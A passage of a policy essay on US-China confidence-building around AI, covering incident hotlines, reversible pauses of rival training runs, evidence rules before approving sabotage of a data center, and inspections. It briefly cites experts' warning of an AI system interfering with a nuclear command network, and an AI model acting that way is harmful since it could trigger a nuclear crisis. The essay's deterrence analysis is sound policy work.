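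In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they include no enforcement or verification. This makes them easier to agree on, but neither government would have a guaranteed way to check what the other told it.

American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals, which include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and human control over consequential cyberattacks. A hotline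 could help within minutes only if both governments had already agreed who would answer and what evidence they would exchange.

The planned channel is for incidents, so it would do little to help a government that suspects a harmless data center. The two countries could also use it to announce large training runs, much as the nuclear centers carry treaty notifications.

### Steps that a state can undo

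A state that acts on a false alarm will do less harm if it takes a step it can reverse. Cutting a data center's power for a day delays a training run, while deleting every saved copy of the model may destroy months of work. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let states halt a project together. Inspectors could then examine the project and let it resume if the alarm was false.

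A state is also more tempted to act on weak evidence when the step is milder. If a pause did a tenth of the harm of a destructive attack but was just as useful against a real threat, the threshold in the strike rule would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent. The state would then act on many more false alarms, though each mistake would do less damage. It might also use pauses to hold back a competitor.

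A pause, like any early step on the escalation ladder, works as a warning only if the saboteur admits to causing it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for making each side's readiness to sabotage so well known that nobody misreads a cyberattack. But it also says that attacks that leave few signs of intrusion have an advantage, and notes that the unpredictability of training runs would provide cover for them.

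### Rules for a government's own decisions

A government can reduce all three kinds of mistake by setting rules for itself before a crisis. Directive 203 already tells American analysts to explain their uncertainty, but it doesn't say how much evidence officials need before they approve sabotage. A rule for those officials might have five steps:

1. Analysts trace every report to its origin, and count origins rather than reports.
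2. Officials don't approve sabotage unless at least two independent origins support the main claim.
3. Analysts outside the agency planning the attack write the best case that the target is harmless, that the failure was an accident or that someone else was responsible.
4. The leader receives this dissent in the same document as the recommendation, with a list of the site's known civilian users.
5. Approval expires after two weeks, so that officials have to consider any new evidence.

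Tracing the evidence to its origins would have shown how much of the case against al-Shifa depended on one soil sample, and Clinton's cabinet would have learned from the list of users that the factory made medicines. In the worked example, requiring a second independent source prevented 88 of the 98 mistaken strikes.

A leader who adopts such rules can also waive them. Officials could turn the written dissent into a formality by assigning it to someone junior. Good intelligence about a secret AI project may come from a single spy, so a strict rule could also prevent a justified attack. An exception for emergencies would be reasonable, but officials who believe time is running out are the most likely to misuse it.

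### What could start soon

The remedies differ in how much they need from a rival and how long they would take. The times here are rough guesses:

| Remedy | What it needs from the rival | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on sources and dissent | Nothing | Weeks |
| Backups and better cyberdefenses | Nothing | Months to years |
| Incident channel | Agreement on staffing and alerts | Months |
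| Promise not to attack | Belief that it is sincere | A day to announce, perhaps years to be believed |
| Declared runs and chip records | Consent to monitoring | Years |
| AI inspectors | Consent, and confidence in the inspector | Unknown |

A state that hosts inspections has to trust the inspecting state not to use what it learns for an attack, even though inspections are meant to reduce the need for trust. Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression, or an agreement to share AI's benefits, might help states move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement.

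The remedies that could start soonest would give a government very little information about what is happening inside a rival's data center. Until inspections exist, a government's best protection against attacking a harmless data center is probably its own rules about what evidence justifies an attack.

Either country could also begin declaring some large training runs without waiting for a treaty. The other country could not confirm the declarations at first, but it could compare them with satellite images and with the models that companies later released. Each declaration would also identify a possible target, so a cautious government might start with runs whose loss it could tolerate.
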